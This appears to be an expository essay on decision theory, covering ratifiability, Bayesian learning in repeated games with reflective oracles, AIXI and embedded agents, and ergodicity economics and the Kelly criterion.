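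Jeffrey's ratifiability test favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If you have decided to take only the closed box, it is probably full, and taking both would bring you an extra 1,000 dollars, so your decision isn't ratifiable. If you have decided to take both, the closed box is probably empty, and you would still rather take both. Jeffrey had hoped to reach the causal theorist's answer this way without using causal notions. He later came to think that Newcomb problems aren't real decisions, because an agent so sure of the correlation can't regard herself as choosing freely. Joyce (2007) replies in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that an agent's beliefs about what she will do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it, and that by making up her mind she creates new evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation.

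In the Damascus case, neither option is ratifiable. If the man has decided to stay, fleeing looks better, by 0.89 to 0.01. If he has decided to flee, staying looks better, by 0.99 to −0.09. A rule that permits only ratifiable options would therefore permit neither.

A more flexible response is to let deliberation take time. The philosopher Brian Skyrms models an agent who starts with a probability for each of her options and calculates their expected utilities. She then raises the probability of any option that is worth more than her present mixture of options, and recalculates. Hájek cites this model as a counterexample to the claim that such probabilities are idle. If the man starts at 0.2, fleeing looks better and his probability of fleeing rises, whereas if he starts at 0.7, it falls. If he adjusts it in small steps, it settles near 0.45, where both options are worth 0.45 and he has no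 reason to change it further.

Philosophers disagree about what the resting point means. Frank Arntzenius treats the final probabilities as the decision itself. But the man has to be in one city or the other tomorrow, and a probability of 0.45 doesn't determine which. He could toss a weighted coin, and if Death couldn't foresee the result, he would have roughly an even chance of surviving. But the coin toss would be a third option, which the story has to exclude. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues instead that an agent can rationally do something she knows she will regret, as long as she maximises causal expected utility using beliefs that reflect all her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. At the resting point the two cities have equal expected utility, so the man may go to either, even though he will wish he had chosen the other as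 soon as he decides.

This gives the causal theory a definite verdict, but the numbers behind it are odd. At the resting point the man values each option at 0.45, yet he gives himself a 1 per cent chance of surviving tomorrow, because he still believes that Death's forecast is 99 per cent reliable.

Gaifman's principle would stop the wavering earlier, in one of two ways. If the man judges that his choice has no bearing on Death's appointment book, he must settle on one probability that Death will be in Damascus, keep it however his inclinations shift, and flee only if it is above 0.55. But this means disregarding his inclinations, which are his best evidence of where Death will be. If he judges that his choice does have a bearing on the book, as Gaifman thinks Eve should about the closed box, he expects to die in either city and stays at home. He then has to treat an entry that Death has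 already written as though it still depended on him.

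## Can expected-utility maximisers hold consistent beliefs about one another?

In the Damascus story, Death forecast the man's choice but did not have to be an expected-utility maximiser. When two expected-utility maximisers meet, each has to forecast the other. Suppose Ann and Ben play matching pennies. They show heads or tails at the same moment, and Ann wins if the coins match, while Ben wins if they differ. Winning has utility 1 and losing 0. If Ann thinks Ben will show heads with probability q, her expected utility is q from heads and 1 − q from tails, so she should show heads when q is above 1/2. But to find q she has to work out what Ben expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end.

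Game theorists usually stop the regress by assuming that the players are in a Nash equilibrium. The only equilibrium in matching pennies has both players choosing heads or tails with equal probability. But Ann may have no reason to believe that Ben is playing his equilibrium strategy. If he showed heads in most of their earlier games, she would do better to show heads than to toss a coin. A Bayesian instead starts with a prior over her opponent's possible strategies and updates it as she observes his play. Ben does the same, so each needs a prior that allows for the other's actual strategy.

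### Learning from a grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave conditions under which expected-utility maximisers learn to predict one another's play. The players repeat one game forever and see every past action. A strategy is a rule that gives the probabilities of a player's next action after any history. Each player knows her own payoffs, has a prior over the others' strategies, and maximises her expected utility, with later rounds counting for less. She needn't know the others' payoffs or believe that the other players are rational. But her prior must contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. The players' forecasts then become accurate, and their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Kalai and Lehrer's formal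 condition is slightly weaker than the grain of truth, and Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

A small probability is enough because it limits how often a player can be badly wrong. Suppose Ben always shows heads, and Ann's prior gives that strategy a probability of 0.001. Her prior then gives any run of heads, however long, a probability of at least 0.001. The probability of the run is also the product of her forecasts in each round, so at most nine of those forecasts can give heads a probability of 1/2 or less, since ten would bring the product below 0.001.

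The condition is easy to meet if the players consider very few strategies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, retell Kalai and Lehrer's example of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Every strategy in the example cooperates until some round t, which can be infinite, or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for ever. After the first defection, each player is certain that the other will keep defecting, so she should defect too. Before it, she only has to decide when to start. So her best reply to any prior over these strategies is another of these strategies. But the players don't consider strategies that forgive a single defection.

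The grain of truth problem is to find a much larger set of strategies that still contains the best replies to priors over it.

### A predictor that the opponent can run

The set of all strategies is uncountable, which makes it too large for any prior to give each strategy a positive probability. The set of strategies that a computer program can carry out is more promising. It is countable, and it includes almost any strategy a person could describe precisely.

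Suppose Ann forecasts Ben's play with a program that reads the history and always returns a probability that he will show heads next. Ben gets a copy of the program. Before each round he runs it, then shows tails if it returns 1/2 or more and heads otherwise. The program therefore never gives more than 1/2 to what he does next, and Ann loses whenever her forecast favours either side. Ben's strategy is also a program, because it runs hers and adds one step. If Ann's prior gave his strategy a probability of 0.001, she could make at most nine such poor forecasts, but she goes on making them for ever. Her prior must therefore give it a probability of zero. The same method works against any forecasting program, so no computable forecaster has a grain of truth about every computable strategy, meaning that none gives every such strategy a positive probability.

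Ann could protect herself from Ben's trick by adopting a prior that covers all computable strategies but is itself uncomputable. Her own best reply might then be uncomputable too, in which case an opponent who considers only programs would have no grain of truth about her. The players also can't both predict each other by running each other's programs, because Ann's would have to simulate Ben's, which would have to simulate Ann's, and neither would finish. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks about Westley.

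### Two impossibility results

In papers published in 1997 and 2005, the economist John Nachbar showed that the difficulty doesn't come only from computers. According to Wyeth and colleagues, his results apply to repeated games with two features. No action is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does, and a player who can't randomise would do worse by moving first than by moving second. Matching pennies has both. In such games, no set of strategies can satisfy all of these conditions:

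- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- Caution and symmetry: the set includes simple variations on its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails exchanged.
- Purity: for every strategy in the set that randomises, the set contains one that doesn't and that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- Consistency: each player always has an approximate best reply in the set.

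The argument is roughly as follows. Suppose the set contains Ann's best reply to her prior. By purity, we can take a version of it that never randomises. By symmetry, the set also contains the strategy that always shows the opposite side to hers, and Ben may be using it. By learnability, Ann comes to predict what Ben will show. She could then win every round by showing the same side, but her supposed best reply loses every round.

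This problem arises quickly with natural priors. Suppose each player thinks the other is tossing a coin of fixed but unknown bias and starts with a uniform prior over the bias. After seeing six heads in ten rounds, Ann gives heads a probability of 7/12, so she shows heads for certain. Each player expects the other to behave like a biased coin, but shows one side for certain unless her own forecast is exactly 1/2.

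Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, reached a negative result without assuming that the players are Bayesian. In their example, Ben buys Ann an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. If the coins differ, Ann buys Ben a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other values these things. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. If the history leads Ben to give Ann's heads a probability of 0.127, he is indifferent only if

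0.127 u(buying a cone) + 0.873 u(eating chips) = 0.127 u(drinking a coke) + 0.873 u(buying a shake).

If his utilities are drawn at random from a continuous range, they satisfy this equation with probability zero. There are only countably many histories, and so only countably many such equations. Each player will therefore almost surely show a definite side in every round, so they can't both forecast well. If Ben is certain to show heads and Ann foresees it, she will show heads too, and if Ben foresees that, he will show tails.

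This simple version assumes that the players care only about the present round, but Foster and Young's theorem allows any amount of patience. It covers two-person zero-sum games in which every Nash equilibrium gives each action some probability. Each payoff is shifted once by a small random amount before play begins, and each player learns only her own payoffs. If the players learn only from observed actions and the shifts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict, and play never settles close to equilibrium. A player "learns to predict" if the average squared error of her forecasts falls to zero, so occasional mistakes don't count as failure. Foster and Young write that the failure occurs "a positive fraction of the time". They prove the result for patient players by showing that good forecasts would require both players to randomise for many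 rounds in a row, which would again require an exact coincidence among the payoffs.

The theorem holds for every method of learning, but it leaves room for more sensible belief than its title suggests. Suppose Ann knows the distribution Ben's tastes were drawn from and updates on his play without error. She may be right that half of all the people who could have produced this history would now show heads. She is wrong only about the actual Ben, who is certain to show tails. An onlooker who counted heads over thousands of rounds might even find the frequencies close to equilibrium. Ann's beliefs are then consistent and as good as her evidence allows. Foster and Young's result limits what rational players can find out about each other, whereas Nachbar's bears directly on whether their beliefs and best replies can be consistent.

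### An oracle that may toss a coin

The program that defeats Ann's forecasts relies on her program returning a definite number that Ben can look up and contradict. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a predictor that avoids this problem, called a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. You give a reflective oracle a program, an input and a number p, and ask whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. The program may toss coins, and it may also consult the oracle, even about itself. If the program might never finish, the oracle's answers divide the probability of that happening among the possible outputs.

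A program built to contradict the oracle can query it on whether the program will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| Oracle's chance of answering yes | Program's chance of outputting 1 | Answer the definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |

The only consistent oracle answers yes with probability 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with the same probability, and the oracle has made no mistake. As a result, nobody can use the oracle to discover that a probability is exactly 1/2, because a random yes looks the same as a definite one.

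The oracle also ends the regress in matching pennies. Suppose Ann's program queries the oracle on whether Ben's program shows heads with probability above 1/2, then shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Ben's program makes the same query about Ann's, but shows tails for yes and heads for no. Each program finishes after one query, without simulating the other. If Ben's probability of heads were above 1/2, Ann's program would always show heads, so Ben's would always show tails, a contradiction. If it were below 1/2, Ann's would always show tails, so Ben's would always show heads, also a contradiction. Ben's probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, and so must Ann's. The two programs play the Nash equilibrium, although neither has its own source of randomness.

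### Players who share an oracle

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, used reflective oracles to build a large set of strategies in which Bayesian agents have a grain of truth about one another. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, find that the earlier paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and they supply the missing proof. Their set contains every strategy that a program can carry out with the help of one particular reflective oracle, and so it contains every ordinary computable strategy. Three facts make it work:

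- With the oracle, a program can compute the probabilities of everything a player might observe, given the game and the other players' strategies.
- Best replies stay in the set. Ties are the main difficulty, because closer and closer estimates of two values never prove that they are equal. The player avoids this by building a program that outputs 1 with probability ½(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1), where V is the value of an action on a scale from 0 to 1, and asking whether that probability is above 1/2. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.6, the probability is 0.55 and the answer is yes. If they are worth the same, the answer may be random, but either action is then a best reply.
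- The set contains a strategy that works like a prior over the whole set, in that it gives every history at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any given member does. Programs that never finish would normally prevent this, but the oracle fills in their missing probabilities.

Players who forecast each other with this last strategy have a grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to them. In any computable repeated game that they know and can observe fully, Bayesian players almost surely come to play approximately as in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than ε by switching strategy. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up randomising almost evenly, even though a Bayesian never needs to randomise.

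Nachbar's result doesn't apply because the set lacks purity. In round t, one of its members queries the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite of what the answer indicates. Every strategy that never randomises is on the list, so each of them takes an action in at least one round that this member would never take. Foster and Young's proof needs payoffs that vary over a continuous range, whereas Wyeth and colleagues allow only computable payoffs. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is almost surely not computable, so the two theorems are about different games. It isn't obvious which games model human tastes better. People's tastes may well vary continuously, but nobody can state a payoff to infinitely many decimal places.

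Wyeth and colleagues also consider players who don't know what game they are in, or even that other players exist. Bayesian players may never learn these things, because trying something new can look too dangerous. Suppose an agent can take a safe 0.5 units of utility every round or open a door. She thinks the door leads to 1 unit a round for ever with probability 0.1, and to nothing for ever with probability 0.9. If she maximises expected utility, she never opens the door, so she never learns where it leads. Wyeth and colleagues therefore switch to Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each such player is within ε of her best response tends to 1.

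This result is broader, but the players who achieve it no longer maximise expected utility. The agent at the door will eventually pick the hopeful hypothesis and open the door. If the hypothesis is false, she gets nothing for ever, but she still counts as playing a best response, because the theorem compares her only with the best she could do from that point on.

### Right in the limit

Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a series of approximations that get as close as you like to the oracle's behaviour, but it can't compute how close each one is. Similarly, a program can guess whether another program will ever finish by outputting "no" until the other one finishes and "yes" from then on. The output always ends up correct, but someone who reads "no" can't know whether it will change.

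Because the ideal strategies are limit-computable, machines can approximate them in the limit, which is true of few other models of perfectly rational players. This is little help to an agent who has to act after a limited time. Her approximation may still be badly wrong, and she cannot know when it will improve. More computing power would bring her closer to the ideal strategy, but she still would not know how close she was.

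The players must also share one oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues call critical and find hard to justify. Suppose Ann and Ben are driving towards each other, and each has a program that drives on the left if the oracle's answer is that the other's program is more likely than not to do so, and on the right otherwise. One reflective oracle has both programs always driving on the left, another has both always driving on the right, and a third has both choosing at random with even odds. Ann and Ben pass safely if they both consult the first oracle or both consult the second. If Ann consults the first and Ben the second, they crash, and each driver's oracle is wrong about the other driver's program. A shared oracle therefore settles in advance some of what the players were supposed to learn about each other. Wyeth and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that members of a common culture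 or the parts of a single mind might have something like a shared oracle.

### AIXI and its place in the world

A single agent meets the same obstacle when it tries to form beliefs about a world that contains it. The clearest case is an ideal agent called AIXI, which relies on a prior that goes back to Ray Solomonoff. Imagine feeding random bits to a universal computer, one that can run any program. The universal prior probability of a sequence x is, in one standard version, the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

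M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

In the universal prior, a 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple hypotheses count for more. If a program of L bits generates what the agent observes, then by the same reasoning as for Ben's run of heads, at most L of the agent's forecasts can give the truth a probability of 1/2 or less. The universal prior comes close to listing every possible state in advance, since it includes every hypothesis that a program can express. But no program can compute it, for the same reason that no computable forecaster could cover all of Ben's strategies.

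Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. In each round it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Each of its hypotheses is a possible environment, which gives the probability of any series of observations and rewards for any series of actions. AIXI follows the policy π that maximises

Σ w(ν) V(π, ν),

where w(ν) is the prior weight of environment ν and V(π, ν) is the total reward that π can expect there. In other words, it maximises expected utility with a version of the universal prior.

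AIXI can't include itself among its hypotheses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating her. AIXI treats its policy as fixed from outside, so it can't consider that an event in the world might alter its reasoning. It is also harder to compute than any environment it considers, because it has to find the best policy for all of them together. If two AIXIs played matching pennies, each would be part of the other's environment, and neither would have a grain of truth, meaning a prior that gives positive probability to its actual environment.

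One natural repair is to apply the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations, so that the agent's hypotheses must predict its own actions too. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. The agent now treats its actions as evidence about the world, somewhat as in evidential decision theory, and this can distort what it learns. Suppose one hypothesis gives the agent's actual action a probability of 0.5 in each round and the actual observation 0.9, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.6. The odds of the second hypothesis against the first grow by a factor of 0.54/0.45, or 1.2, in every round. After 20 rounds they are about 38 times what they were at the start, although the second hypothesis is worse at predicting observations.

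Wyeth and Hutter show that this kind of learning can fail even in about the simplest environment possible, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and then observes the digit it chose. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will copy the action. No program can generate this sequence, since otherwise the agent's prior would contain a hypothesis that predicted everything correctly, and the agent would learn it. The proof therefore lets an adversary choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself. They also prove that the agent learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions the adversary picks, if it rescales its prior's probabilities for the next symbol to add up to 1. Without rescaling, these can add up to less than 1 because some programs never finish. Whether the result extends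 to environments that involve chance is an open problem.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include programs with access to a reflective oracle. The agent's policy is then no harder to compute than the worlds it considers. They acknowledge a serious limitation: this agent still has unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how such an agent would reason about improving itself.

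*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to groups of agents. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that contains the agent and any others. As well as predicting its observations, the agent assigns probabilities to its own actions, although Levi considered such probabilities useless in deliberation. If its prior contains a grain of truth, its forecasts converge to the truth, and several such agents can predict one another without a regress. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct such a prior, which covers all computable universes and favours simple ones.

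Expected-utility maximisers who treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do can cooperate where defecting is the rational choice in ordinary game theory. Suppose mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. If an agent assigns probability s to a similar agent making the same choice as she does, her expected payoff is 3s from cooperating and 4(1 − s) + s, or 4 − 3s, from defecting. She should therefore cooperate when s is above 2/3. A causal decision theorist would still defect, because defecting gives her 1 more than cooperating whatever the other agent does.

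Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity supports this kind of reasoning. Describing two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000, so the prior gives more weight to universes whose agents resemble each other. The belief in similarity therefore follows from the prior, but this doesn't show that a causal theorist is wrong to ignore similarity when she chooses, so the disagreement over Newcomb's problem remains unresolved.

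The agents' convergence is also limited. Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds well to the true similarities between them, and a subjective equilibrium, in which each responds well to the similarities she believes in. They prove convergence only to an approximate subjective equilibrium. Suppose two identical agents each put s at 1/2 and therefore defect in every round. They will soon predict each other's defections perfectly, but since neither ever cooperates, neither will see that the other would have cooperated too.

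## Is it a mistake to maximise expected value when gains and losses compound?

A gambler who bets on a fair coin has no opponent to predict and can list every possible result in advance. Expected value can still mislead her if each win or loss multiplies her wealth. The physicist Ole Peters has made one such bet well known, and Peters and Adamou (2026) treat it as the standard example of their approach in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*. The gambler keeps all her wealth in the game over repeated tosses of a fair coin, gaining 50 per cent on heads and losing 40 per cent on tails.

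A gambler who maximises expected money will always play, because each round multiplies her expected wealth by ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a win and a loss, in either order, multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If she starts with 100 dollars, two rounds can go as follows.

| First two tosses | Wealth |
|---|---|
| Heads, heads | $225 |
| Heads, tails | $90 |
| Tails, heads | $90 |
| Tails, tails | $36 |

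The average is $110.25, or 5 per cent growth a round, yet three of the four histories leave her poorer. In a long series about half the tosses land heads, so her wealth is multiplied by about √0.9, or 0.949, per round. After 100 rounds her expected wealth is about 131 times her starting wealth, but if she gets 50 heads and 50 tails she has only about 0.005 times as much as she started with. She needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, and the chance of that is about 14 per cent. More than nine-tenths of the expected wealth comes from histories with 65 heads or more, which together have a probability below 1 in 500.

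### Two kinds of average

Expected wealth is an ensemble average, an average over all possible outcomes at one time. An enormous crowd of gamblers, each tossing her own coin, would have about this much on average. A time average follows one gambler over a single, increasingly long history. Peters and Adamou call a quantity ergodic if the two averages are equal. Wealth in the coin game is non-ergodic because the crowd's average grows by 5 per cent a round, while almost every gambler in it eventually loses about 5 per cent a round. Gamblers who pooled their money after each toss would each get close to the crowd's average, but a gambler playing alone can't do this.

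The trouble arises because gains and losses multiply. Suppose instead that a gambler starts with 1,000 dollars, each toss adds 500 dollars or takes away 400 however much she has, and she can go into debt. Her first toss still leaves her with 1,500 dollars or 600, as in the original game. But she now gains an average of 50 dollars a round, whether the average is taken over many gamblers or over many rounds played by one. After 100 rounds, she has about an 86 per cent chance of being ahead, compared with 14 per cent in the original game.

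Taking logarithms turns the original game into one of this simpler kind. Heads adds ln 1.5, or 0.405, to the logarithm of her wealth, and tails subtracts 0.511. The average change is −0.053 a round, and by the law of large numbers a single long history will show the same average. The change in log wealth is therefore ergodic, and because its average is negative, a single gambler's wealth tends to shrink over many rounds.

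### How much to stake

She can make the game favourable by betting only part of her wealth. If she stakes a fraction f on every toss, her log wealth grows on average by

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f).

The slope of this function is zero when 0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f), which gives f = ¼. Each toss then multiplies her wealth by 1.125 or 0.9. One head and one tail together multiply it by 1.0125, so she gains about 0.62 per cent a round, and 100 rounds with equal numbers of heads and tails leave her with 1.86 times her starting wealth. If she stakes half, the factors are 1.25 and 0.8, which cancel. If she stakes more than half, her wealth shrinks in the long run.

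This rule is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon’s Information Theory and Applications* gives the fraction of wealth to stake as the expected gain per dollar staked, divided by the product of the possible loss and the possible gain per dollar. For Peters's coin this is 0.05/(0.4 × 0.5), or ¼ again. For a bet that doubles the stake with probability p and otherwise loses it, the formula reduces to 2p − 1, the version in *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game*. With a 0.6 chance of winning, a gambler should therefore stake 20 per cent of her wealth each time, and her wealth will then grow by about 2 per cent a round.

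The rule depends on accurate probabilities. Kelly analysed a gambler who divides her money among the horses in a race. Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, explain that her wealth grows in the long run only if her probabilities are closer to the true ones than those implied by the bookmaker's odds. If the double-or-nothing bet wins with probability 0.6 but she thinks the probability is 0.8, she will stake 60 per cent of her wealth and lose about 8 per cent a round in the long run. Peters and Adamou acknowledge that they make the "small-world" assumption that the agent knows all possible events, their probabilities and their effects on her wealth. Their objection to expected utility is therefore separate from Savage's worry about worlds too large to survey.

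### From a betting rule to a theory of choice

Daniel Bernoulli had proposed in 1738 that the utility of wealth is its logarithm, so that a gain of 10 per cent is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. His reasons concerned how much money is worth to its owner. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters argued that Bernoulli had inadvertently replaced average winnings with the growth rate of one person's wealth over time. Bernoulli can't have had that argument in mind, because he was also willing to accept the square root of wealth, which doesn't measure growth in this way. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer had proposed the square root in a 1728 letter to Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus.

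Peters and his collaborators have turned the observation into a programme called ergodicity economics. It starts from the dynamics of a person's wealth, the rule by which it changes. Peters and Adamou model an agent who chooses the option whose probability of leaving her richer than any alternative would approaches 1 as time passes. To express this as something to maximise, they look for a function v of wealth whose changes are ergodic, which they call the ergodicity transformation. The agent maximises the average rate at which v grows, and she makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is v.

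One can find v by rescaling wealth so that its random fluctuations are the same size at every level of wealth. If the fluctuations have size b(x) when wealth is x, the slope of v at x must be proportional to 1/b(x). If a gambler's fluctuations double whenever her wealth doubles, the slope of v must halve, as the slope of the logarithm does.

| Size of the fluctuations | Ergodicity transformation |
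|---|---|
| The same at every level of wealth (additive dynamics) | Wealth itself |
| Proportional to the square root of wealth | Square root of wealth |
| Proportional to wealth (multiplicative dynamics) | Logarithm of wealth |

Peters and Adamou also describe dynamics in which fluctuations shrink as wealth grows. A person who becomes rich in such a world is likely to stay rich, and economists would call the function that maximises growth there risk-seeking. They claim that the dynamics of a person's wealth, not her psychology, determine what she should maximise. On this view, a person who seems cautious by temperament may be responding sensibly to multiplicative dynamics, and her apparent utility function should change if those dynamics change.

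Some kinds of wealth have no suitable transformation v, because the average change in v must also be the same at every level of wealth. No v meets this condition for someone with a steady salary and some savings in shares. The fluctuations in her savings are proportional to their size, so v would have to be the logarithm. But her salary adds a larger percentage to small savings than to large ones, so her log wealth grows faster on average when she is poor. The logarithm becomes accurate only once her savings are so large that the salary hardly matters. Peters and Adamou give the examples of a worker with no savings, whose wealth changes additively, and an investor with a lot of capital, whose wealth changes multiplicatively, but many people are somewhere in between.

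### What the coin refutes

Three claims are easy to confuse: that people should maximise expected money, that they should maximise expected utility, and that a rational person may have any utility function she likes. The coin example is a strong argument against maximising expected money, at least for someone who wants to end up richer and must play alone. But Bernoulli had already abandoned that rule in 1738, and few economists would defend it in general.

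Peters has also charged, much more broadly, that expected-utility theory and the theories derived from it make "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected-utility theory assumes nothing about processes over time. It ranks probability distributions, and it can apply to a choice that one person makes only once. It doesn't require anyone to receive the expected utility, either over many rounds or by sharing with copies of herself in parallel worlds.

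Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof supports this reply, because it relies only on the agent's preferences between gambles and doesn't assume that she plays any of them more than once. Peters and Adamou object that a person lives in only one world and has no access to an average over imagined ones. But expected-utility theory uses the average only to represent the agent's ranking of the gambles and doesn't imply that she will receive it.

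Expected-utility theory by itself also doesn't recommend staking everything you own on Peters's game. An agent with logarithmic utility would refuse to do so even once, because the toss would lower her expected utility by 0.053. If she can choose her stake, she bets a quarter of her wealth, as Kelly advises. The theory recommends staking everything only to agents whose utility functions make that attractive, such as one whose utility is proportional to money.

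Peters and Adamou sum up their criticism in the slogan "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". They add that such an agent is certain to lose utility over time unless her utility function is the ergodicity transformation. Taken literally, this is false. An agent with utility −1/x, where x is her wealth, is more cautious than one with logarithmic utility. She stakes about an eighth of her wealth on each toss, and her wealth grows by about 0.47 per cent a round, so her utility rises too. She gets richer more slowly than the Kelly gambler because she prefers to take less risk.

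A stronger objection to expected-utility theory is that it allows any utility function. Peters complained in 2011 that people can abuse this freedom to justify reckless behaviour. A gambler whose utility is proportional to money will stake everything on every favourable coin toss, even though she knows she will almost surely end up with next to nothing. She still satisfies every axiom of the theory, and she may be right about every probability.

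Peters's proposal would fill the gap by giving the agent an aim. Rao (2021), in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, asks why everyone should share that aim. A professional gambler may want her wealth to grow as fast as possible, while someone at a friendly poker game usually has other reasons for playing. Rao adds that caring about growth is itself a psychological assumption, and that Peters tends to mix up the claim that people do maximise growth with the claim that they ought to. The advice "if you want the fastest long-run growth, maximise expected log wealth" is sound for multiplicative dynamics, but it gives no reason to want the fastest growth.

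### Samuelson and the square root

A defender of growth might answer that the aim hardly matters, because everybody prefers more money and the Kelly gambler will almost surely end up richer than anyone with a different strategy if the game is long enough. The economist Paul Samuelson spent years attacking this inference. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), he accepted that the growth strategy is virtually certain to come out ahead, but denied that this makes it the best strategy for any finite number of rounds, however large.

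Take an agent whose utility is the square root of her wealth. Starting with wealth 1 and staking a fraction f, she gets from one toss an expected utility of

½√(1 + 0.5f) + ½√(1 − 0.4f).

This is highest when (1 − 0.4f)/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.64, which gives f = ½. She therefore stakes half her wealth and has a long-run growth rate of zero.

The best fraction of her wealth to stake is the same whether the game lasts one round or 10,000. Her final wealth is the product of the factors from each round, and the square root of a product is the product of the square roots. Because the tosses are independent, her expected utility after n rounds is the expected square root of one round's factor, raised to the power n. She can't do better by varying the fraction between rounds either. Before the last toss she will want to stake half of whatever she has, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier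 toss.

After 100 rounds, for a gambler who starts with wealth 1, the three stakes compare as follows.

| Share staked | Wealth after 50 heads and 50 tails | Expected wealth | Expected square root of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.86 | 3.46 | 1.59 |
| One half | 1.00 | 11.8 | 1.86 |
| Everything | 0.005 | 131.5 | 0.97 |

By her own measure, staking half is as good as having 3.46 times her starting wealth for certain, while Kelly's stake is as good as having only 2.54 times. After 1,000 rounds, her expected utility is about 498 with her own stake and about 106 with Kelly's, so the Kelly strategy isn't a good approximation to hers. She also declines to stake everything, since that is worse for her than not playing at all, which has utility 1.

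Samuelson's claim and the Kelly gambler's are compatible. The Kelly gambler has about a 69 per cent chance of being richer than the square-root agent after 100 rounds and about a 96 per cent chance after 1,000, and is almost certain to be richer after 10,000. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson conceded that such an opponent would beat him in this sense while he followed his own tastes for risk. But the probability of being richer doesn't measure how much richer. In the 4 per cent of histories where the square-root agent is ahead after 1,000 rounds, she may be richer by an enormous factor, and those histories supply about 96 per cent of her expected utility.

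A critic can fairly say that the square-root agent's case resembles the lotteries over lives, where a minute chance of a vast prize outweighed everything else. Her utility has no upper limit, and in very long games she relies on extraordinary luck. But capping utility doesn't lead her to the Kelly criterion. Economists often use a family of utility functions, including the square root, the logarithm and −1/x, under which a person stakes the same share of her wealth however rich she is. Those with an upper limit are all more cautious than the logarithm, so an agent who uses one stakes less than Kelly recommends and, like the square-root agent, prefers her own strategy at every horizon.

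Samuelson's earlier argument about long series concerned bets of a fixed size. A colleague refused a favourable coin bet from him but said he would take 100 of them, a story retold in The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, answered that a long series makes a loss very unlikely but also makes the worst loss much larger. If the colleague would refuse a single bet however much he had won or lost so far, he should refuse the hundredth bet. That makes the ninety-ninth the last, so he should refuse it too, and so on back to the first. Ross (1999) shows that expected-utility maximisers nevertheless commonly accept long series of good bets. The backward argument requires the colleague to refuse at every level of wealth he might reach, and many people would accept the bet once they had won enough.

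### How long is the long run?

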